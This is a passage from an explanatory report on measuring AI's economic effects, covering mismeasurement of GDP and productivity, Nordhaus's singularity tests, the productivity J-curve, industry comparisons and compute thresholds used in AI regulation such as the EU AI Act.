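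Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that this kind of error changes headline growth much today. They expect it to matter more if AI becomes a substitute for workers instead of a tool for them, because human labour would then no longer limit the output of better AI. Customers would also compare the price of AI with wages instead of with last year's models, and that price might fall more slowly.

### Free use

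Many people use chatbots without paying. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on rented computing, half for subscribers and half for free users, and earns $800 million from household subscriptions. GDP includes the $800 million but nothing for the free service. The $500 million spent on free users is an intermediate input, like the cost of a free sample.

Korinek and McKelvey start from computing instead of revenue, so their method includes free use. With their markup of 1.5, AI GDP would include $750 million for the free half of the service. This helps measure how much AI people use, but it values a free answer as if the user had paid the usual price. Some users would have paid nothing, and others much more.

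A free service can lower GDP. If a household stops paying $300 a year for help with its tax return and uses a free chatbot instead, consumer spending falls by $300 unless the household spends the money on something else. Brookings' *Counting AI* adds that AI increasingly does unpaid household work, which GDP has never included, and that companies build AI features into existing software without raising the price. If the price index does not treat those features as an improvement, the accounts show no increase in the quantity of software.

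## Detecting an AI-driven acceleration in growth

Companies' purchases of AI equipment can speed up growth for a few years, but a lasting acceleration usually requires a sustained rise in total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

Suppose capital's share of income is 0.4 and an AI boom raises the growth of capital services from 2.7 to 5.2 percent a year. Output growth then rises by 1 percentage point. When spending levels off, the capital stock grows more slowly and output growth returns to its old rate, though output stays higher than it would have been. If TFP growth rises by 1 point instead, output grows at least 1 point faster for as long as TFP growth stays high, even without an equipment boom.

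Labour productivity rises in both cases. The quarterly labour productivity figures therefore cannot distinguish an investment boom from an acceleration.

The computer era shows how small and slow an acceleration can be. In BLS's figures for private nonfarm business, TFP grew 0.9 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, 1.3 percent from 2000 to 2007 and 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, note that Solow remarked in 1987 on the missing productivity gains from computers. Economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed significantly to US growth. By then, the technology had spread further and statisticians had improved their methods, for example by counting software as investment.

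TFP growth also varies widely from year to year. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* shows growth of 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 percent in 2022, 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If swings of that size continued, an extra point of annual growth would take about 13 years to reach twice the standard error of the average. The pandemic and the recovery probably account for much of the variation, and with swings half as large, it would take about three years.

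### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of a much more extreme acceleration. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, the economy produces output with labour and "information capital", which improves rapidly:

output growth = capital's share × (growth in the quantity of capital + growth in its quality) + labour's share × labour growth

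Whether growth keeps speeding up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when capital becomes cheaper. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital earns a shrinking share of income as it gets cheaper, and growth in output per person eventually stops. If it is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent. Information capital then produces most of the new information capital, and growth keeps accelerating.

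In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the labour force constant, assumed that capital improved by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth looked ordinary for decades and became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rose faster and faster, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

In the model, all technical progress takes the form of better capital, so TFP may not reveal an acceleration. If price indexes tracked the quality of that capital perfectly, growth accountants would record the improvement as growth in capital services, and TFP would not rise. Growth led by investment can therefore last if machines replace labour easily enough, and capital's share of income should then rise.

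Nordhaus devised six tests of whether the US economy was on this path. The table adds more recent figures, most of them from BLS and the last from Highfill and Samuels.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | More recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | No update |
| TFP growth rises | Negative: 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s | 0.6% a year in 2007–19, 1.0% in 2019–25 |
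| Capital's share of income rises | Weakly positive: up 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Roughly 40%, too imprecise to show a trend |
| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | Negative | Up 0.3% a year in 2007–19, down 0.1% in 2019–25 |
| Information capital makes up more of the capital stock | Weakly positive | Intellectual property supplied 47% of capital services growth in 2019 and 59% in 2024 |
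| TFP speeds up outside information technology | Negative | −0.4% a year in 2022–23 in industries that use less AI |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 percent, which would happen around 2100 if the recent trend continued. Information capital would take more than a century to reach about 80 percent of the capital stock.

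The newer figures do not change Nordhaus's conclusion. TFP growth has recovered from its low rate after 2007, but only to the rate he found for 2000 to 2014. Intellectual property has become more important, while information processing equipment, which includes AI servers, contributed 0.3 percentage points to capital services growth in 2024, down from 0.5 in 2019. However, BLS's detailed capital data stop in 2024, so they miss the sharp rise in computer investment since then.

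The version Nordhaus published in 2021 also tests whether capital is becoming much cheaper and whether wage growth is speeding up, according to a forum post summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?* Both tests were negative. The price test is a poor guide to AI, because BEA's price index for business computers rose in 2024 and 2025 while the cost of AI computing fell. Overstating computer prices also makes the stock of information capital look smaller than it is, which biases two more of the tests against finding a singularity. It also raises measured TFP, which biases the TFP test towards finding one.

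One reader of the forum post objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. The straight-line projections are hard to reconcile with the model, which predicts that growth will speed up as capital's share rises. The projections are reasonable evidence that a singularity was not close when he wrote, but weak evidence about when one might arrive. The 20 percent threshold is also too high for the tests to reveal much about a smaller acceleration. If US growth doubled to 5 percent a year and stayed there, it would transform public finances but remain far below that threshold.

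### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before it raises it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute this to investment that the national accounts do not count. A company that adopts computers also has to retrain its staff, redesign its work and write new procedures. These changes help it produce more for years, but the accounts mostly treat their cost as a current expense.

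The effect follows from the growth accounting equation. True output is measured GDP plus the uncounted investment, so measured growth is too low when that investment is rising quickly. Later, the capital it created helps produce ordinary goods and services, and measured output rises. Because statisticians did not count that capital, they attribute the increase to TFP.

A further correction is necessary because growth accountants give counted capital all the income that labour does not receive. This makes counted capital's share too large by the income that uncounted capital earns, and too small by the uncounted investment, which firms deduct as an expense. To a close approximation, the result is:

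measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − i × (growth of uncounted investment − growth of counted capital) + u × (growth of uncounted capital − growth of counted capital)

Here i is uncounted investment and u is the income of uncounted capital, both as shares of GDP. If uncounted investment, uncounted capital and counted capital all grow at the same rate, both corrections are zero. The error comes from a change in the pace of uncounted investment, not from its size alone.

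Suppose GDP is $34 trillion and statisticians treat all spending on AI model development as a current expense. Spending rises from zero to $300 billion a year over three years and then levels off. Each model comes into use the year after its development. The stock of models loses half its value every year and the owners earn a 10 percent return, so the user cost is 60 percent of the stock. The amounts are in billions of dollars, and the errors are in percentage points and leave out the small terms for counted capital.

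| Year | Spending on models | Services of existing models | Error in GDP growth | Error in capital's contribution | Error in TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | −0.29 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | −0.29 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 300 | 255 | 0 | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| 5 | 300 | 308 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 300 | 334 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

After three years, the measured level of TFP is 0.44 percent too low, and by the sixth year it is 0.1 percent too high. Measured TFP growth is 0.34 percentage points higher in the fourth year than in the third, although true productivity has not changed. An economist who saw only the official figures might conclude that AI had begun to raise productivity.

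The turning point depends on when spending levels off. If spending doubled every year instead, reaching $800 billion in the fourth year, measured TFP growth that year would be about 0.7 points too low. A boom can therefore hide a true acceleration for as long as the boom lasts, and its end can look like an acceleration.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that including intangible investment related to computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. This gap built up over a long period. If it had built up evenly over 30 years, it would have lowered measured TFP growth by about half a percentage point a year.

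The example exaggerates the problem for the models, because BEA already counts much of their development as software or R&D. Spending by the companies that use AI fits the J-curve better. When a bank pays staff to test an AI system for a year and rewrite its procedures around it, most of the cost does not count as investment. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much firms spend this way, so the size of the current AI J-curve is unknown.

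### How the measurement errors combine

The J-curve is only one of the errors in measuring an AI boom. The table shows the direction of each. The figures are percentage points of annual growth, based on estimates and illustrations from earlier sections.

| Error | GDP growth | Capital's contribution | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers' foreign sales missing from exports | Too low by about 0.3 | Little change | Too low by about 0.3 |
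| Price indexes for servers fall too slowly | Too low by about 0.03 | Too low by about 0.1 | Too high by somewhat less than 0.1 |
| Model development not counted as investment | Too low while spending rises | Too low once models are in use | Too low at first, too high later |
| Price indexes for cloud services fall too slowly | Little change | Little change | Little change in total, but too high for business customers and too low for cloud companies |
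| Price indexes ignore better tokens | Too low for household use, exports and training | Too low for models | Too low in total during a boom, but too high for business customers |

The first error lowers measured TFP growth by the full amount of the missing income, because the accounts already count the servers and the chip designers' staff as inputs. The server price error raises measured TFP. The figure of 0.1 for capital's contribution is based on computers earning half a percent of national income, and would double if that share doubled.

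Errors in cloud and token prices mostly shift measured productivity from AI and cloud companies to their business customers. An economist who compares industries to find the effects of AI would then credit its users with some of its producers' productivity.

The combined effect of the errors goes from negative to positive during the boom. In the first year of the example, the chip and model errors lower measured TFP growth by about 0.6 points and the server price error raises it by less than 0.1, so the total is about half a point too low. If spending then levels off and chip designers' foreign income stops growing, the chip error disappears from growth, the model error turns positive, and measured TFP growth is about 0.4 points too high. Measured TFP growth has then risen by 0.9 points, although true TFP growth has not changed.

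That is close to the largest swing these illustrations allow, since it assumes that statisticians count no model development. If they missed only a third of it, the swing would be about half a point, still slightly larger than the rise in average TFP growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25.

Idle equipment would add to the swing, because it lowers measured TFP until firms put it to use.

### The earlier mismeasurement debate

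Economists have suspected before that poor measurement was hiding a technological boom. US productivity growth slowed sharply in the mid-2000s, just as smartphones and free internet services were spreading, and some people in the technology industry argued that the statistics were missing the gains. Korinek and McKelvey cite two studies of this question, by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and by Syverson (2017). Both concluded that the errors were real but were too small to explain the slowdown and did not match its pattern across countries.

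A measurement error can explain a slowdown in growth only if the error gets worse. If statisticians missed half a point of growth every year before and after the slowdown, correcting the figures would leave the slowdown unchanged. According to BLS, labour productivity growth fell from 2.7 percent a year in 2000–07 to 1.5 percent in 2007–19. For measurement to explain the whole fall, statisticians would need to have understated annual growth by 1.2 points more in the second period than in the first. By 2019, the additional missing output would have reached about 15 percent of private nonfarm business output.

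If the missing income of chip designers kept lowering measured growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, that income would reach 15 percent of GDP in about 50 years. The known errors are large enough to hide or imitate a modest acceleration from AI, but not one that doubled the growth rate.

Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusion about the earlier episode, but argue that AI could be different if it replaces human labour. Better chips and free internet services only assisted people, which limited both their effect on the economy and the size of the measurement errors. Without that limit, growth in AI capacity could appear abruptly in official statistics. Central banks that had been relying on figures showing low growth and low inflation might be unprepared.

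This is close to Nordhaus's condition that the elasticity of substitution must be above 1. Both arguments depend on whether firms can keep replacing labour with computing as it gets cheaper, or whether the remaining human work holds back output. Nordhaus found an elasticity close to 1 for capital as a whole and above 1 for information capital, although the elasticity for equipment may have been below 1 since 2000. Estimates from past technologies may not apply to AI systems that can do a much wider range of work.

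There is also reason to doubt that large-scale replacement of labour would stay hidden. When a firm uses AI to produce more for final customers with the same staff, its measured productivity rises even if the price index for tokens is completely wrong. Nordhaus used the same logic in his sixth test, arguing that hidden improvements in an input should appear as rapid TFP growth in the industries that use it.

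Korinek and McKelvey's concern is stronger when AI output goes directly to final users. If households replaced paid tutors with AI tutoring, no other industry would turn the AI's output into a product with a better price index, so the growth figures would depend on how statisticians measured the quality of the tutoring.

### Comparing industries that use AI with those that do not

Because no line in the accounts isolates AI, Highfill and Samuels of BEA compared industries instead. They used a method called difference-in-difference, which compares the change in one group over time with the change in another. Their equation for 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023 is:

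growth in industry i in year t = industry effect + year effect + β × (1 if the industry uses AI intensively and the year is 2022 or 2023, otherwise 0) + error

The industry effect captures lasting differences, such as faster growth in software than in construction. The year effect captures events that affect every industry equally. The coefficient β is the extra growth of AI-intensive industries after 2021.

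Highfill and Samuels used Census Bureau survey data on 19 broad sectors and classed the top quarter by AI use in 2022 as AI-intensive. These sectors were information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, management of companies, and education. The table shows average growth in percent a year, with every industry weighted equally.

| | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
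| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |

The estimated effect on TFP growth is the difference between the two changes, 1.26 + 0.88, or about 2.1 points a year. It is statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The estimate for labour productivity is 1.3 points, significant only at the 10 percent level.

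About two-fifths of the TFP result comes from a decline in the other industries. Almost all of the labour productivity result does, since AI-intensive industries grew at nearly the same rate as before. The gap can be attributed to AI only if other events affected both groups equally. That is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when the recovery from the pandemic was still affecting restaurants and transport very differently from software companies.

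The result also depends on which sectors count as AI-intensive. When Highfill and Samuels chose them by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the estimated effect on TFP growth fell from 2.1 points to 0.9, with a standard error of 1.0, and was no longer statistically significant. The only change to the group was that finance and insurance replaced education. An estimate that more than halves when one sector is swapped is weak evidence of an economy-wide effect.

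The estimate is also hard to reconcile with how few firms used AI at the time. Only 5.2 percent of companies reported using it in 2022, including those that had only tested it, while another 24.6 percent did not know whether they did. If firms using AI produced a tenth of an industry's output, their TFP would have had to grow about 21 percentage points faster each year to raise the industry's growth by 2.1 points. Large companies adopt AI more often, so AI users' share of output was probably higher than their share of firms, but the required gain would still be very large.

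Some of the estimate may come from producing AI rather than using it, because the information sector includes both and Highfill and Samuels did not try to separate them. Unmeasured inputs could also raise the estimate. For example, if employees used a free chatbot that did not count as an input, their industry would look more productive.

The one result that held in both specifications was lower growth in labour's contribution in AI-intensive industries, by 0.76 points in the main version and 0.86 in the alternative, both statistically significant. This is consistent with AI saving labour, but the pandemic recovery could also have produced it, since other industries were rehiring. Highfill and Samuels call all their results preliminary and recommend more detailed surveys with consistent questions from year to year.

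*AI Utilization and Economic Performance* (2026), another BEA paper, uses finer groups, comparing industries within states. It relates AI use in 2025 and 2026 to earlier economic performance, from 2016 to 2024, so it can show whether heavy users of AI had already been growing faster, but not that AI caused their growth.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. An early effect would be expected there, since the sector includes software companies that both make and use AI. But the move to the cloud can also raise the sector's productivity, because it shifts value added to cloud companies, which need few workers for each server.

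Company surveys also suggest that effects outside this sector are still limited. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. The executives may be too optimistic, or their firms may be making investments that go uncounted, as the J-curve predicts. The survey alone cannot show which explanation is right.

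### Productivity and revisions in late 2026

Carollo and other Federal Reserve economists, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, as companies finish data centres and learn to use the technology.

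The economist Alex Imas reached a more optimistic view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026. He had earlier written that gains found in studies of individual workers were not yet visible in national data. After a large upward revision, he concluded that the national data were beginning to show signs of AI. The disagreement is partly about timing, because productivity growth did rise, but a rise that began before AI spread is poor evidence of its effects.

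US labour productivity growth did not accelerate over the year to the third quarter of 2026. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over that year at almost the same rate as the 2019 to 2025 average of 2.2 percent a year. Growth was faster in the third quarter alone, when nonfarm business productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to the BLS estimate reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, productivity grew by only 0.3 percent.

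BLS published the 3.6 percent estimate on November 5. On November 25, BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than first estimated. If the estimate of hours worked stayed the same, a revision of that size would add roughly 1 percentage point to the quarter's productivity growth and about a quarter of a point to the yearly figure.

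The new GDP estimate also looks more consistent with an investment boom than with a productivity acceleration. BEA attributes the increase in growth since the second quarter mainly to investment and government spending. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew by 5.8 percent, faster than GDP. Imports, which include most AI servers, also increased more than in the second quarter.

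Large revisions are normal and can go in either direction. BEA had earlier raised second-quarter growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. For the last quarter of 2025, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported productivity growth of 2.8 percent. BLS later cut the figure to 1.8 percent because output had grown by 1.5 percent instead of 2.6, according to Trading Economics. A reader who took the first estimate as evidence of AI's effect would have seen that estimate shrink by more than a third within weeks or months.

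The revisions are two to three times as large as Epoch AI's estimate of the effect of Nvidia's missing income on annual growth, but they matter less over longer periods. A revision of 0.9 points to one quarter's annualised growth changes growth over the full year by about 0.2 points. If revisions were typically 0.8 points a quarter and independent of one another, they would change average growth over three years by about 0.23 points. A bias of 0.3 points in the same direction every year would still change that average by 0.3 points, so over several years biases matter at least as much as revisions.

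Total factor productivity (TFP) is the most useful measure for telling a boom from an acceleration, but it is published later than GDP. BLS published its first TFP estimate for 2025 in March 2026. If it keeps to the same schedule, it will publish the first estimate for 2026 around March 2027, and detailed data on the computers and software behind that estimate about a year later.

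## Compute counts used in AI governance

National accounts measure AI in dollars, but many AI rules are based on amounts of compute. Governments use these amounts to decide which models need extra oversight, to measure the computing capacity on their territory and to restrict exports of fast chips. Some proposals would also use them to levy a tax. Rules on models usually use FLOP, the number of calculations in a training run, while export rules use FLOP per second, the speed of a chip.

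### Thresholds on training runs

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law treats them as a source of risk to the whole EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

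A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed other parts of the Act, did not delay these duties.

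In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since used the same number to define a "frontier model" in their own laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

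| Rule | Training threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |
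| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue and spending tests | Introduced in July 2026 |

California counts the compute used for later modifications as well as for the original training run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it would therefore cross the threshold.

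The federal bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) would add tests in dollars. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, and only these companies would need a review by a licensed outside verifier. The bill counts development spending whether a company treats it as an expense or as an asset, so the choice between the two, which adds or removes $1 billion of GDP for a single training project, would not affect a company's duties.

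### How developers count a training run

Developers do their own counting. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, describes two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50 percent utilisation, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

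The architecture method needs no record of the hardware. For many language models, it multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and by the number of tokens in the training data. The factor is six because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. By this method, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

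*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, tested the short formula on Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than a detailed calculation. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Utilisation is a common source of error because it typically ranges from 20 to 60 percent.

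The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin leaves room for dispute over models near the threshold but hardly matters for a model at ten times that level.

The Commission counts compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 examples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes exploratory experiments if their only contribution is what the researchers learned from them. It also excludes the compute that went into a "parent" model whose answers a developer uses for distillation.

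The Commission's guidelines thus treat failures in almost the opposite way to the national accounts, which count the cost of unsuccessful research as investment. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments, discover a more efficient method, and then train its model with 9 × 10^24. The model would be below the guidelines' threshold, but the national accounts would count all the compute as research, with the experiments making up ten-elevenths of its cost.

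### Converting FLOP into dollars

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 takes about 6.9 million hours to do 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of roughly 3,200 H100s would finish in 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million.

The dollar cost of a FLOP changes constantly. The smaller run would cost $28 million at 20 percent utilisation and $9 million at 60 percent. A chip shortage can double rental prices without any increase in computation. The cost also depends on the number format, since an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. The Commission counts operations in every format equally, so a developer that switched from 16 to 8 bits could do the same counted FLOP in about half the chip-hours.

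US export rules adjust for number format. The Commerce Department's October 2023 rules score a chip by its "total processing performance", its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the number format in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), while the rules set the main limit for sales to China at 4,800. Running the chip at 8 bits doubles the speed and halves the length, so the score stays the same.

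### Three rankings of the same countries

Governments also want to know how much compute their country has, for example to judge whether its firms depend on foreign suppliers. The answer depends on whether they measure spending, installed capacity or use. These measures can give different results because a server's owner and user may be in different countries.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
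|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI servers this year | $10 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Chips installed | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| Chips that its firms rent abroad | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Chips that foreign firms rent there | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| Chips that its firms use | 400 | 250 | 650 |

Country A leads in spending because it started late and is catching up. Country B has the most capacity, about 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second, because it bought most of its chips in earlier years. Country C is last in both spending and capacity, but its firms use the most compute, more than two-thirds of it in Country B's data centres.

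Each ranking suits a different purpose. Investment in the national accounts follows the first row, although the accounts would also record Country C's rent as an import of services. A government that wants to inspect chips, cut off their power or plan the electricity grid needs to know what is installed. To identify which companies could train a large model, a government needs to know who uses the chips, including chips abroad.

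### How analysts count chips

No government publishes a full count of AI chips, so analysts infer the number from other data.

One method estimates the number of chips sold by taking a chipmaker's revenue, subtracting revenue from products such as networking equipment, and dividing by an estimated average price. If $85 billion remains, an average price of $30,000 implies about 2.8 million chips, while $35,000 implies about 2.4 million. Sales figures also give little information about whether the chips are running, how many older ones their owners have retired, or where the chips end up, so they suit world totals better than national ones.

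Electricity gives a better idea of where computing power is located, because power stations and grids are national. Korinek and McKelvey start their American estimates from it. If an H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 10 terawatt-hours will run about 760,000 of them continuously for a year. If the data centres used newer chips that did three times the work per kilowatt-hour, the same electricity would run the equivalent of almost 2.3 million H100s. The estimate depends on the assumed mix of chips and on how much of the electricity goes to ordinary servers.

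Korinek and McKelvey take the mix of chips from Epoch AI's list of large AI clusters, which is compiled from company announcements, news reports and other public sources. Such a list can include each cluster's owner, location and chip type, which sales and electricity figures cannot show. It misses clusters that companies keep secret and may include some that they announced but never finished. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the list covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. If publicised clusters contain newer chips than the rest, an estimate based on the list will be too high.

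All these methods usually express the result as calculating speed, so they miss gains in memory and in the connections between chips, as price per FLOP does.

The OECD has developed a different method, based on public cloud services. It counts the "regions" where large cloud companies operate data centres in each country and records whether customers can rent AI chips there. The information is public, and the count shows what an ordinary firm could rent in its own country. But a region may contain a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and the method leaves out private clusters, where much of the largest training takes place.

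Company accounts don't provide the missing data. Economists at the Federal Reserve point out that large cloud companies increasingly lease data centres, so their capital spending could understate the AI infrastructure they use by a growing amount.

Official data collection has begun with energy. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year, and 2025 was the second reporting year. The US Energy Information Administration began pilot studies of data-centre energy use in 2026. Neither provides a national count of AI chips, although better electricity figures would improve compute estimates based on power.

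### A fixed threshold and improving algorithms

Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, would need about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. A developer that used 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 could get a result that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023. The estimate is an average based on how well language models predict text, so it may not hold for other skills, but the compute needed is clearly falling.

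A regulator would have to lower the threshold 27-fold to keep covering models of the same ability. The new threshold would be close to 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough minimum for calling something a general-purpose model, and a very large number of companies would face duties that lawmakers intended for a few.

A regulator that wanted to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold as training compute grows. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. After three more years at that rate, the largest training runs would use 64 to 125 times as much compute, and a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models would also cover models far behind them.

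Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviews twice a year and a focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of their size. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed the Commission's threshold of 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the Commission could not know how much work the threshold would create.

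The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the current one within months. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper from September, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

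The FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years but let the regulator only raise the thresholds, not lower them. This suits a law aimed at the frontier. But if more efficient training gave dangerous abilities to models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

Hardware thresholds become outdated too. Executive Order 14110 also covered clusters with fast connections between the chips and a speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues report that the company xAI built the first cluster of that size in July 2024, nine months after the order.

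### Compute outside the training run

Developers now improve their models by other means as well as larger training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which refines a model after the main run, especially to improve its reasoning. Post-training counts towards the European threshold, but a company that starts from an old model may make it much more capable with little extra compute. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model generally takes on duties under the Act only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

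Some models work through a problem at length before they answer, so their ability depends partly on how much compute the operator uses for inference. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on that compute. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s serving customers would do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than 100 times the European training threshold.

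A threshold for inference compute would be hard to write, because a high total may mean only that many people are asking simple questions. Compute per answer would be a better measure of a model's ability, but the operator can change it at any time. Counting all inference would not close the gap in current rules.

### The case for thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is the most suitable metric for an initial filter to identify which models regulators should examine more closely. Training compute is related to a model's abilities, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle check it. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but regulators can run them only after the model exists, and they can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

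Critics of compute thresholds and most supporters agree that compute is a poor measure of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what policymakers care about and what they can measure, because most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a single cutoff. A threshold used as a filter can also make some mistakes if they can be corrected, as they can under the EU's system of rebuttal and designation.

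Companies may keep training runs just below a compute threshold to avoid regulation. Brookings reports this worry about California's law, which also has a revenue test of $500 million. Erben and colleagues reply that cutting compute makes a model less capable. This argument is convincing for large cuts but weak for small ones, because a developer that reduced a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP could make up the difference with only about three months of algorithmic progress at the threefold annual rate.

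Verification is the least settled part of the case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Erben and colleagues propose requiring both counting methods and comparing the results, investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting whistleblowers. Cloud companies could also supply records, but it is unclear whether the AI Act authorizes the Commission to demand them. In distillation, a developer that buys answers from another company's model cannot measure the compute used to produce them.

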